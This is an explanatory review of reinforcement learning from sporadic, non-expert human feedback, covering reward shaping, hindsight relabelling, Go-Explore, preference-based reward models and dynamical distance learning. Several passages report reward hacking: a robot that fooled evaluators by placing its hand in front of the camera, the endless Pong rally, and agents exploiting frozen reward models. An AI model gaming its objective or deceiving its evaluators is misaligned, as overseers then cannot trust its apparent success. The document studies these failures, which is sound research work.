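# Learning from sporadic non-expert human guidance in reinforcement learning

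## Rewards, exploration and human feedback

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. After each action, the agent's surroundings change and it receives a reward, a number that measures how good the outcome was. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm shifts the agent's behaviour towards actions that earned more reward. This approach has produced game-playing programs and robots that grasp objects. However, someone must first write the reward, which is harder than it sounds for an ordinary household task.

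Researchers have tried for more than two decades to get part of the training signal from people. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) surveys several such approaches, which it argues are useful because people can often judge how well a task is done even when they couldn't do it themselves. This is a good reason to use them. In one experiment the survey describes, the agent became better at the task than its trainers.

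The people who give feedback in this setting are mostly untrained. They give it occasionally, often long after the agent has acted, and some of it is wrong. The harm caused by wrong feedback depends on how the system uses it. Many systems use the feedback to train a reward model, a neural network whose output the agent tries to maximise, so errors in the feedback can become errors in the agent's objective. Other systems use the feedback only to choose where the agent explores.

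### A robot in four rooms

*Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called Human Guided Exploration (HuGE). One small task from the paper is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary. A simulated robot starts in the bottom right of four rooms and has to reach a target in the top right. It cannot go straight up, so it has to go through the two rooms on the left.

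The *state* describes the situation at one moment, here the robot's position (x, y). An *action* is either a step in one of eight directions or staying put. The agent chooses actions according to its *policy*, which assigns each action a probability in each state. An *episode* is one attempt, from the start until time runs out, and a *trajectory* is the record of its states and actions. The agent receives a reward at each time step. Its objective is to maximize the expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount factor γ slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

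### The two jobs of a reward

As Torne and colleagues observe, a reward function does two separate things. It defines success, and it leads the agent there.

A *sparse* reward is 1 at the target and 0 everywhere else. It defines success exactly but gives almost no guidance on how to reach it, because every attempt scores zero until one succeeds by chance, which can take a very long time. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) gave a simulated robot arm the task of putting an object on a particular shelf, with a reward only for completing it. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained for a billion frames without once receiving the reward.

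A *dense* reward gives the robot a score at every step, for instance a higher one the closer it is to the target. In the four rooms, this fails if distance is measured in a straight line. The spot just under the dividing wall scores well, and walking left, the only useful move, lowers the score. Ecoffet and colleagues call such a reward deceptive, and their example is a household robot that heads for the coffee machine and ends up in a dead end. Measuring distance along the actual route would work, but the reward's designer must already know the floor plan.

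In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) tried a family of distance-based rewards for a robot arm on pushing, sliding and lifting tasks, and none of them produced a working policy. In some runs the arm learned to leave the box alone, because a clumsy push in the wrong direction reduced its reward. They also point out that the agent was optimising a distance at every step, although success required only that the object be near the target at the end.

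*Potential-based reward shaping* can guide an agent's search without changing which policy is best. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), a guess at how promising the state is, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the sparse reward for each move from s to s′. When these added terms are discounted and summed over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), where s_0 is the first state and s_T the last. If Φ is zero at the end of every episode, only −Φ(s_0) remains. The agent's actions cannot affect this value, so the best policy stays the same.

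Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, tested how far that protection goes. They learned Φ from image comparisons made by a small vision-language model (a network that takes pictures and text) instead of a person. They then replaced the model with a program whose accuracy they could set. On a simulated door-opening task with every label wrong, the shaping steered the arm away from success and early learning was poor, but the agent still learned to open the door. Adding a learned reward directly to the sparse one instead hindered learning on three of the five tasks in their main comparison. One limit of the door-opening result is that a program already detected when the door was open, so the definition of success never depended on the labels. Another is that the cancellation argument concerns which policy is best, not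 how long the agent takes to find it.

### Learning from where the robot ended up

One way to get a dense signal without designing one uses a *goal-conditioned policy*, which takes a target state as an extra input, so the same network can produce the moves for reaching the far corner or the nearest doorway. The policy is written π(a | s, g), the probability of action a in state s when the goal is g.

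If the robot fails to reach its target, its trajectory still correctly demonstrates how to reach the place where it stopped. Andrychowicz and colleagues compare this to a hockey shot that misses the net on the right but would have been good if the net were further to the right. *Hindsight relabelling* means treating a state the agent reached as if it had been the goal.

Here is a short trajectory on a grid. The robot starts at (6, 1) with a target at (6, 5), on the other side of the wall. It moves left to (5, 1), left again to (4, 1), then up to (4, 2), and time runs out. Under the sparse reward, that is three steps and nothing learned. With relabelling, every later state serves as a goal for every earlier one, and the three steps give six training examples:

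| State | Action taken | Relabelled goal | Steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 1) | left | (5, 1) | 1 |
| (6, 1) | left | (4, 1) | 2 |
| (6, 1) | left | (4, 2) | 3 |
| (5, 1) | left | (4, 1) | 1 |
| (5, 1) | left | (4, 2) | 2 |
| (4, 1) | up | (4, 2) | 1 |

How to use these examples is a separate choice. Andrychowicz and colleagues recompute the reward for each new goal and pass the result to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. In their toy test, the agent had to set a row of switches to a given pattern, flipping one switch per step. It succeeded with at most 13 switches without relabelling and with 50 when relabelling was used.

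*Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a simpler method called goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL). The agent picks a goal and runs its current policy. The algorithm relabels the trajectory as in the table and adds the rows to a growing dataset. It then trains the policy to imitate the data, without using any reward, by raising the probability of each recorded action given the state, the relabelled goal and the steps left. The whole process then repeats.

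In the third row of the table, the robot took three moves to get from (6, 1) to (4, 2), though with a diagonal step it could have taken two. This is not an error under GCSL, because the objective is to be at the goal when the time is up, with no bonus for arriving early. The guarantee that such imitation leads to the best policy requires, among other conditions, that the same action in the same state always has the same result.

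### Exploring too little, exploring too much

Relabelling teaches the robot to reach places it has already been, which do not include the target. The hope is that the network generalises, so that a policy good at reaching many nearby goals will also act sensibly when given a new one.

Agents trained with GCSL often fail to reach goals unlike those they have practised. Torne and colleagues tested GCSL on a floor of nine rooms, with the agent starting in the middle and the target in a room at the top. The agent had practised on goals in the bottom corners. When given a goal beyond a wall, it walked into the wall. It had no experience of going round, and its new trajectories could hardly teach it to do so because they ended at the same wall.

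This is only a tendency. In *A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024), an agent received one image of a block in the left-hand bin and no reward, even for success. It learned to move the hand, then to push the block, then to pick it up, before it had ever put the block in the right place. The researchers admit that they have no clear theory of why this works. Exploration by generalisation can evidently succeed, but nobody can predict where it will.

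The usual remedy is to reward the agent for novelty. A typical bonus is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to a state, so a state visited a hundred times earns a tenth of the bonus for a state visited once. This keeps the agent from getting stuck at the wall, but it makes the agent explore everywhere. When Torne and colleagues repeatedly sent the agent to the least visited places on the nine-room floor, it found the target room only after visiting all the others. Exploring nine rooms is feasible, but a kitchen with ten doors that can each be open or shut has 1,024 arrangements, and the person who wants the microwave open cares about very few of them.

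### Go back first, then explore

Novelty bonuses have a second weakness, which Ecoffet and colleagues split into two faults. An agent can lose track of a promising area and never go back to it (*detachment*). Or it sets off for that area and its own random exploratory moves throw it off course on the way (*derailment*). Their answer, Go-Explore, is a loop:

1. Keep an archive of the states visited so far, with similar states grouped into cells.
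2. Pick a cell from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
3. Return there without exploring on the way.
4. Explore from there, for example with random actions, and add any new cells to the archive.

On the shelf task where PPO found nothing, this loop quickly found trajectories that filled each of the four shelves, two of which are behind latched doors. After a further training stage turned those trajectories into robust policies, the robot succeeded in 99% of trials. An agent given a novelty bonus with the same grouping of states found no reward in fifty times as many frames. *Go-Explore* (2019), an earlier paper by the same researchers, compares the process to lighting a house one room at a time, each time starting from a room already lit.

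Step 3 is easy in a simulator, which can reload a saved state. A physical robot has to walk back, which requires a goal-conditioned policy. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that uses such a policy. Because goal-conditioned policies struggle with distant goals, Ecoffet and colleagues trained theirs to follow the best known chain of cells rather than aim directly for the last one.

A person can help with step 2. The heuristics that pick a cell have no information about which side of the house the target is on, but someone glancing at two positions can often tell. Ecoffet and colleagues listed learning which cells to return to as a variant still to try. HuGE uses human comparisons to guide this choice and trains the policy with hindsight relabelling, so the comparisons affect which data are collected but are never the training target.

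### From "this one is closer" to a distance

The question for the person should be easy. "How far is this from the goal, in units?" is not. "Which of these two is closer?" is, and a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns a pile of such answers into numbers. Let d_A and d_B be the estimated distances of two states from the goal. The model's probability that a person picks A as the closer is

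P(A) = exp(−d_A) / (exp(−d_A) + exp(−d_B)).

With distances of 1 and 2, this is 0.368 / (0.368 + 0.135), or 73%. Only the difference between the distances affects the result, so distances of 5 and 6 also give 73%. Equal distances give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

A network assigns a distance to every state, and training adjusts the network to make people's answers as probable as possible under the formula. The estimated gap settles near 1 if 73% of answers favour A, and near 2.2 if 90% do. The distances are therefore in units of agreement rather than metres, so two states end up far apart when people rarely disagree about them.

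Mistaken answers have a disproportionate effect. When the model already gives A a 73% chance, an answer for B shifts the estimated gap about 2.7 times as much as an answer for A, because its error is larger. This evens out over many answers but may not over a few dozen.

The same formula serves reward models, with the total reward of a clip of behaviour in place of the negative distance.

### What can be wrong with the answers

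The literature often describes human feedback as sporadic, asynchronous, noisy and non-expert, but these terms mean different things. *Sporadic* feedback arrives rarely and irregularly during training. *Asynchronous* feedback doesn't require the agent to pause or the person to watch live. *Noisy* feedback contains errors. *Non-expert* feedback comes from a person with no training in the task, the robot or the algorithm. Experts can also give noisy feedback, for example when they are tired, and someone who has never seen a robot may be nearly perfect at telling which of two pictures shows the microwave further open.

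A method can tolerate one flaw in human feedback and fail on another. Delay, for example, does no harm when a trainer compares two stored positions, because which one is closer to the target does not change. It can matter when a trainer watches live and calls out "good" or "bad". Zhang and colleagues describe a method that interprets such calls relative to the agent's current skill. Under that reading, a move that earned praise early in training is merely normal once the agent has improved, so applying the old praise to the newer policy is misleading. They also report an experiment with synthetic feedback in which convergence depended critically on whether the feedback was of the kind the algorithm assumed.

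Infrequent feedback can leave the network with no answers about areas the robot has just reached. If nobody has answered since the robot entered the third room, the network's distances for that room are pure extrapolation, however careful the earlier answers were.

Human errors also need to be separated into independent and shared ones. Suppose each person is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. A majority of three is then right about 90% of the time, and adding people improves this further. Now suppose everyone judges by straight-line distance and picks the spot under the dividing wall. Adding people then only makes the wrong answer look more certain. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue, expertise, instructions and interface design among the factors that shift human judgements, and adds that labels can drift over time. None of these produces the independent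 errors assumed in the first example.

Machine judges have biases of this kind too. On four tasks, the vision-language model that Müller and Kudenko used preferred the second picture in a pair at least 80% of the time, although each pair was shown in both orders. Shuffling the order turns this bias into something close to random noise, but it doesn't correct a shared error about what "closer" means.

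### What a synthetic teacher can and cannot show

Most experiments in this field involve people only at the end or not at all. They use a *synthetic teacher* instead, a program that answers the agent's questions from a known reward or distance function. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, gives two reasons for this. People answer too slowly for researchers to try out many algorithms, and a person's true reward function cannot be inspected, so there is nothing to score the result against.

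A flawless teacher would be unrealistic, so alongside a perfect "oracle", Lee and colleagues built teachers with one fault each. One chooses between clips at random according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities, and another flips 10% of its answers. A third skips pairs in which neither clip is good, and a fourth calls two clips equal when they are nearly tied. The last is short-sighted and gives more weight to the end of a clip, so that a moment ten steps before the end counts about a third as much as the final one. Two leading reward-model methods still worked well when the teacher skipped pairs or declared ties, and on a hard four-legged walking task those teachers were more useful than the oracle. Both methods often did badly when the teacher could give wrong answers.

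Such simulations are useful because they can isolate one fault, vary its size and repeat the run many times, which would be impractical with volunteers. But the results depend on how the programmer models noise. The 10% teacher errs as often on large differences as on small ones. Torne and colleagues instead add Gaussian noise to the distances their synthetic human uses to compare states. If each distance gets its own independent draw with a standard deviation of 1, that teacher is wrong about 24% of the time when two states differ by 1 unit, and 47% of the time when they differ by 0.1. This is probably closer to how people err, and easier on the learner, since most of the mistakes are between similar states, where they matter least. Tolerating one kind of noise therefore doesn't show that a method can tolerate the other.

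The larger gap between these two synthetic teachers and people is that neither teacher ever misunderstands the question. Both also treat the programmer's reward as a complete and correct description of the task. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes writing a reward that faithfully encodes a complex real-world task as "often difficult, ambiguous, or even infeasible", which is the usual reason for asking people. Suppose the reward for a robot hand counts only whether a pen ends up at the right angle, while people also dislike seeing it nearly dropped. Their answers will then differ from the synthetic teacher's in a consistent direction. Adjusting the noise level can't reproduce that difference, because random errors make the teacher less reliable without changing which answer it favours.

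In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) still let either a person or a simulated oracle answer their algorithm's queries. The oracle's answers are based on the environment's true reward. Human answers can work better than automated ones. Torne and colleagues found that their agent learned better in a simulated kitchen from volunteers' answers than from answers computed with a distance function they had written.

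## Learning a reward model from comparisons of video clips

An agent learning an Atari game from the screen can need thousands of hours of play, which is too much for a person to watch and score. The usual solution is to ask a person about a small sample of the agent's behaviour, fit a reward model to the answers, and use the model to score everything else. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled this idea up to deep neural networks. An earlier system called TAMER had already fitted a reward model to human scores, though on much simpler tasks, and in some other early systems the agent learned only during episodes in which the trainer was giving feedback. Most later reward-model methods are variations on the 2017 paper's training loop, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats that paper as the field's primary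 reference.

### Three processes that run side by side

The loop consists of three processes:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to maximise the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. A second process cuts short clips out of the resulting trajectories and shows them to a person in pairs.
3. A third process fits the reward model to the answers collected so far and passes the updated model back to the first.

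The processes run asynchronously, so if the person stops comparing clips for a while, the agent keeps practising with the latest version of the reward model. Because the reward changes while the agent is learning, Christiano and colleagues chose learning algorithms that can handle such changes.

The person compares two clips and picks the better one, calls a tie or answers "can't tell", in which case the system discards the pair. The clips last 1.5 seconds for simulated robots and 1.7 seconds for Atari games. Christiano and colleagues chose these lengths by timing people's answers. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, the time per answer grew in proportion to the clip, and the researchers chose the shortest clip in that range. Single frames would have required many more comparisons for the same result. The researchers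 asked for comparisons instead of scores because people were more consistent when comparing clips.

On the robot tasks, the first quarter of the comparisons show an untrained agent, as do the first 500 on Atari. The system then asks for comparisons less and less often, and on Atari the rate has halved by about 5 million of the 50 million time steps. The early answers give the agent a sensible reward to maximise from the start, and the later ones cover situations it could not reach before.

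### Turning answers into rewards

The reward model assigns a number to each time step, but the person judges a whole clip. The Bradley–Terry formula therefore uses each clip's total predicted reward in place of the negative distance. It gives P(A) and P(B), the predicted probabilities that the person prefers clip A and clip B, respectively.

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which adds up

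−[μ_A log P(A) + μ_B log P(B)]

over all the answers. Here μ_A is 1 if the person picked A and 0 if they picked B, and a tie sets both μ_A and μ_B to one half.

Suppose clip A has three steps with predicted rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and clip B has three with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The totals are 1.5 and 0.5, so the model gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. If the person picks A, the loss is 0.31. If they pick B, the loss is 1.31, and training lowers all three predictions for A and raises all three for B by the same amount. A single answer doesn't show which step led to the choice. The network can learn that only from many pairs, when similar moments appear repeatedly in the clips that people prefer.

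Adding the same constant to every prediction would not change these probabilities, so the answers don't determine where zero lies. Christiano and colleagues normalize the predictions to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before the agent uses them.

They also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. Under the plain formula, the chance of a mistake falls to almost zero when one clip is far better than the other, but a tired rater can press the wrong key on any pair. The corrected probability that a person prefers clip A is 0.9 × P(A) + 0.05, which never goes above 95%. When the totals differ by 5 and the person picks the worse clip, the correction reduces that answer's effect on the estimated gap to about a ninth. It does not protect against mistakes that many people share.

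The reward model is an ensemble of three networks, each fitted to a different random resample of the answers, and the agent's reward is the average of their rescaled predictions. To choose which clips to compare, the system draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, uses each network to predict which clip the person will prefer, and shows the person the pairs on which the predictions vary most.

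The evidence for choosing questions this way is poor. Christiano and colleagues found that on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. A public reimplementation of their code, *learning from human preferences*, uses one network and random pairs because that seemed more likely to succeed in early trials. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues also dropped the ensemble because they found that it slowed training and did no better than random choice.

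### Whose judgements they were

The paper describes its feedback as coming from non-experts, which is true of most of the benchmark results but not of the best-known demonstrations.

| Task | Comparisons | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Six simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Contractors |
| Two simulated robot tasks (Reacher and Cheetah) | 700 each | One of the researchers |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Contractors |
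| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | The researchers |
| Running on one leg | 800 | The researchers |
| Driving level with other cars in Enduro | About 1,300 | The researchers |

The contractors on the robot tasks were not familiar with the environments or the algorithm. Contractors received one or two sentences about each task, and they had to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average, so a task needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. For Atari, Christiano and colleagues estimated that the labour cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. The 5,500 pairs of clips covered about half a percent of what the agent did.

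However, the instructions contained a fair amount of expertise and were close to a hand-written reward, with a person doing the measuring. For the one-legged Hopper robot, contractors had to look first at how far the joint nearest the pointy end moved to the right, and use its height only to break a tie.

The backflip is the most striking result because nobody had a ready-made reward for it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that teaching it took less than an hour of a person's time, while writing a reward by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant flip. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) mentions the backflip when describing what half an hour of feedback from a non-expert can achieve. But the people who judged the backflips had designed the algorithm, so the result is weak evidence about novices.

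The same gap remains in more recent work. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025) used a version of this training loop to teach a real 220-gram drone to fly continuous loops, with 1,000 human comparisons and under five hours of labelling and training combined. The only annotator was the person who had hand-written a reward for the same manoeuvre. Excluding ties, that person's choices agreed with their own reward 60.7% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is a good argument for asking people for comparisons instead of writing rewards, but the study doesn't show how well someone outside the project would have done.

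### Where human answers helped and where they failed

On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as a synthetic teacher's to equally efficient, depending on the task. With 1,400 synthetic answers, agents did slightly better on average than agents that received the true reward, possibly because the fitted reward also gives credit to behaviour that usually comes just before success.

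Each human result comes from a single run, while the synthetic curves average five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari. A modest difference between a person and the synthetic teacher on any one task could therefore be due to chance.

On Ant, a four-legged walker, human answers clearly produced better results than synthetic ones, partly because of the instructions given to the contractors. These put standing upright first and speed second, which turned out to be a useful intermediate goal. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less effective.

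Untrained judgement worked better in Enduro, a racing game. The agent scores by overtaking, but random steering almost never gets it past another car, so a synthetic teacher that looks only at the score rarely has a difference between clips to report. The contractors favoured clips in which the car was making progress towards overtaking, which gave the agent a signal to learn from before it had passed anyone. The agent outperformed one trained with the same learning algorithm on the real score. The contractors' answers thus served both functions of a reward described earlier, defining success and guiding the agent towards it.

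In Qbert, human answers worked less well than synthetic ones. The player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing their colours while avoiding enemies. With 5,500 synthetic answers, the agent eventually performed near the level of ordinary reinforcement learning, but with the same number of human answers it never learned to beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a clip of under two seconds is too confusing to judge in this game, even for someone who has just played it.

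On most of the Atari games, training with human labels worked about as well as training with the same number of synthetic labels, or in many cases with 40% fewer. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the human labels were less effective because of mistakes, disagreements between contractors, and uneven timing. Contractors signed up for slots and worked at different rates, so many labels could arrive in one short stretch of training and cover a narrow range of situations. On Hopper, the researchers attribute an irregular learning curve to one contractor who did not follow the usual schedule. They did not test this explanation by varying the timing alone, but it is plausible. It matters for sporadic feedback because running the processes asynchronously lets a person answer late but does not make the answers equally useful whenever they arrive.

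### The endless Pong rally

The clearest failure in the paper occurred with synthetic labels, so human error did not cause it. Christiano and colleagues collected 5,000 labels, close to the 5,500 in their normal Atari runs, but collected them all at the start of training. In Pong, collecting no later labels sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. It hit the ball back and forth in extremely long rallies, repeating the same sequence.

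Their explanation is that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player constantly misses the ball and rarely scores, so early clips probably contain plenty of evidence about losing points and little about winning them. Suppose the model assigns −1 to losing a point and 0 to winning one, and that an attacking shot wins the point 60% of the time and loses it otherwise. In the real game, attacking is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average and a rally is worth 0, so the agent should attack. Under the partial reward, attacking is worth −0.4 and a rally is still worth 0, so the agent should rally forever. Leike and colleagues add that a reward model can overestimate the value of situations on which it has received no feedback, which gives the rally a positive value.

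A better learning algorithm would only find the rally more reliably, because the policy is already doing well at an objective that is wrong. This is the main difference from exploration-only guidance, where the agent never maximises a fitted reward.

The labels in Pong were correct but covered too little. Evaluators gave wrong labels to a robot that OpenAI describes, which was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to put its hand between the object and the camera. In the video it appeared to be grasping the object, so the evaluators approved. More labels from the same camera angle would not have helped. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

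### Adding demonstrations

Comparisons also fail when the agent never does anything worth comparing. In Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game with rare rewards, clips of an untrained agent usually show nothing of interest. Ibarz and colleagues trained agents from preferences alone on this game and on Private Eye, and saw no progress on either.

To address this, the researchers first trained the agent to imitate recordings of an expert game tester, before annotators began comparing clips. The recordings stayed in the agent's memory during later training, and an extra term in its objective continued to favour the expert's actions. In some experiments, the system also paired each clip from the first 500 comparisons with a random clip of the expert's play and automatically labelled the expert's as better. This added 1,000 comparisons without more human labelling.

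Across nine games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level, and a single recorded episode often helped. About 1,000 comparisons were enough for the combined method to beat pure imitation on seven games. It also outscored the demonstrator at Pong and Enduro, though this demonstrator lost at Pong by eight points on average. In Montezuma's Revenge, demonstrations helped the agent make progress, but with automatic labels it reached only about 3,000 points, far below the tester's average of 33,220.

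Demonstrations can also do harm. In Enduro, the tester's driving was mediocre, and imitating it limited the agent's performance. A method that needs a skilled player also loses some of the advantage of learning from people who can judge a task but not perform it.

The gains from demonstrations are best judged by comparing agents within this study, because Ibarz and colleagues also switched to a different learning algorithm, DQN. Without demonstrations, their agent scored 1,600 on Enduro with 6,800 synthetic labels, while the 2017 agent scored 0 with 5,500. On Beamrider, their agent scored 3,000 and the 2017 agent scored 10,000.

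The researchers also hired contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning, whose answers were clearly worse than synthetic ones on three games. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The resulting reward sometimes favoured dropping the ball on purpose, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, which the game's score does not penalise, and the agent became passive. They also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created "reward pits", places where the agent got stuck repeating something useless, although the same kind of help had worked very well in Enduro in 2017.

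Ibarz and colleagues measured a mistake rate of 5–10% among their annotators. Giving a synthetic teacher similar error rates barely hurt performance in most games, although it did hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. In Pong and Breakout, the annotators' consistent preferences seem to have done more damage than their mistakes.

### When the feedback stops

If people keep comparing clips during training, they can catch an exploit soon after it appears. Once the agent starts dropping the ball, for example, clips of dropped balls turn up in the comparisons, and people can mark them down. Ibarz and colleagues tested how much this continued feedback matters by freezing the reward models from their most successful runs and using them to train new agents from scratch. The frozen models didn't help significantly in any game, although a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. In Hero,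 Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse, and their actual score collapsed while their predicted reward rose.

The first agent's success had therefore hidden the faults in its reward model. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, looked for the cause in simpler environments. In one, the agent earned reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. The original agent mostly stayed there, so there were few clips of the outer room, and the reward model sometimes predicted falsely high rewards for it. A new agent trained from scratch could find these false rewards and settle on them. Averaging the predictions of five networks removed the problem in this small environment, because each network's false peaks tended to be in different places. The ensemble may therefore be worth keeping even if it is a poor way to choose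 questions.

On a simulated running robot, McKinney and colleagues found that giving the original agent more practice between rounds of questions made that agent better but made its reward model worse at training a new agent. They suspect that the clips came to show almost nothing but good running, so the reward model got little information about how to progress from a clumsy start.

Fresh feedback reduces such exploitation but may not end it. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models, though scores sometimes dipped temporarily even with continuing feedback. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of the loop on small language models, using a larger reward model instead of people to give the feedback. Exploitation shrank from round to round, especially when they fitted each new reward model to the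 answers from all the rounds so far, but some remained after the fourth.

Another approach is to ask people only about what a hand-written reward gets wrong. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts with a rough reward and learns a correction to it from comparisons between the agent's behaviour and that of a safe reference policy. When the rough reward ranks a pair wrongly, the method tends to lower the score of the bad behaviour rather than raise the score of the good one. In simulations with synthetic answers, this needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The agent still maximises the corrected reward, so any fault the comparisons miss remains in its objective.

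Christiano and colleagues used untrained contractors, allowed for random answers and never paused the agent to wait for an answer. In the 2018 study, contractors answered in batches about every six hours, and the agent took some 1.2 million steps between batches. Torne and colleagues therefore overstate the demands of this line of work when they motivate HuGE by saying that earlier methods require constant, synchronous, high-quality feedback. The method does need people to keep answering for as long as the agent is learning, because the agent continues to exploit the reward model's errors between batches.

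## Dynamical distance learning: exploring from a state a person picks

People who compare clips of a walking robot show where it should go and, over hundreds of answers, which movements bring it closer. The agent could learn which movements help by itself, so Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, ask people only for the goal. In dynamical distance learning (DDL), the agent learns from its own trajectories how many steps separate two states. Every so often, a person picks the most promising of a few recently reached states, and the agent earns reward for approaching it.

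### Distance measured in steps

The training data for these distances takes no human time to produce. DDL uses the same relabelled examples as GCSL, but it ignores the actions and trains a network to predict the number of steps remaining to the goal. In the earlier grid example, the training targets include 1 step from (6, 1) to (5, 1) and 3 steps from (6, 1) to (4, 2).

Let s_i and s_j be the states at times i and j of the same trajectory, with i no later than j. The network's prediction is d(s_i, s_j), and training minimises

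½ E[(d(s_i, s_j) − (j − i))²],

where E is the average over randomly drawn pairs. The mean minimises a squared error, so if the agent once took 4 steps between two states and another time took 8, the network should predict 6. The *dynamical distance* is the average number of steps that the current policy takes from one state to another, counting only the episodes in which it visited both. A clumsy policy produces long distances, so the network has to train on recent trajectories and keep up as the policy improves.

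Hartikainen and colleagues first tested the idea on a point robot in an S-shaped maze, where the learned distances were measured around the walls rather than through them. This avoids the problem that straight-line distance caused in the four rooms. The method underestimates long distances, because a journey too long to fit into an episode never appears in the data, but the researchers did not find this a major problem in practice.

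### One round of training

The method repeats four steps:

1. The agent runs its policy and stores the trajectory.
2. The distance network trains on pairs of states from recent trajectories.
3. If a question is due, a person sees the final states of the last few episodes and picks the one closest to what they want. This state becomes the goal g.
4. A standard learning algorithm called soft actor-critic (SAC) trains the policy, with −d(s, g) as the reward in each state s.

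As in Go-Explore, the agent returns to a state it has already visited so that it can explore from there, but a person chooses the state instead of a heuristic. The agent heads for this goal and then acts at random for the last tenth of the episode. If it ends up somewhere better, the person can pick that state next time.

The policy minimises the cumulative distance

E[Σ_t γ^t d(s_t, g)],

which adds up the remaining distance at every step t. Ignoring the discount, a three-step route costs 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 and a four-step route costs 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10, so shorter routes are better. Hartikainen and colleagues prove that alternating between fitting the distances and fully retraining the policy leads to the shortest route. The proof applies only if the same action in the same state always has the same result.

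### The risky path

A simpler, greedy policy, which always takes the action with the smallest estimated distance to the goal, can fail badly. In an example from Hartikainen and colleagues, the agent can take one of two routes. The risky route passes through one state, from which the agent reaches the goal with probability p and otherwise falls into a trap it cannot leave. The safe route passes through two states and always reaches the goal.

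The dynamical distance excludes episodes in which the agent never reached the goal, so the risky route counts as 2 steps and the safe one as 3, whatever the value of p. A greedy agent therefore takes the risky route even if it fails 99 times out of 100.

The cumulative objective also counts the time the agent spends in the trap. Suppose an episode has ten time steps and the network estimates that the trap is 5 steps from the goal. If we ignore the discount and the starting state, which both routes share, the safe route has a total of 2 + 1 = 3. The risky route has a total of 1 if it succeeds and 1 + 8 × 5 = 41 if it fails, which averages 21 if the two outcomes are equally likely. The risky route is worth taking only if it succeeds more than 95% of the time.

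However, the 5 in this example is the network's extrapolation. No trajectory leads from the trap to the goal, so the training data contains no correct value for that pair. If the network happened to output 0, the agent would again prefer the risky route. Hartikainen and colleagues' derivation supporting the cumulative objective doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the agent always reaches the goal fairly quickly.

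Later work attributes the flaw to the distance itself. In *ChronoSRL*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) compare two actions that both take 200 steps when they succeed, but one succeeds in 90% of attempts and the other in 10%. The learned distance is the same for both actions, but the expected waiting times, after discounting, are 226 and 587 steps. They therefore train their network on failed attempts too, as evidence that reaching the goal takes longer than the time observed. In their simulated tests, a policy that followed the distance alone learned nothing.

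*Learning Temporal Distances* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) instead defines distance using the probability of reaching the goal, so a state from which the agent rarely reaches it counts as far away. This distance also satisfies the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third state is never shorter than the direct distance. Dynamical distances don't guarantee this property, which helps an agent join pieces of known routes into a new one.

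The risky path is a good argument against acting greedily, but it does not explain DDL's results on a simulated valve-turning task. The simulator was deterministic, so no path carried that risk, yet the greedy version still failed to learn. Hartikainen and colleagues write that they do not fully understand why the cumulative version works better there.

### Ten choices for a robot hand

Hartikainen and colleagues trained a real robot hand to turn a valve by 180 degrees, once from low-dimensional state readings and once from camera images of only 32 by 32 pixels. The hand comes from *ROBEL* (2019), a set of benchmark tasks for low-cost robots, and each action sets the positions of the hand's nine joints.

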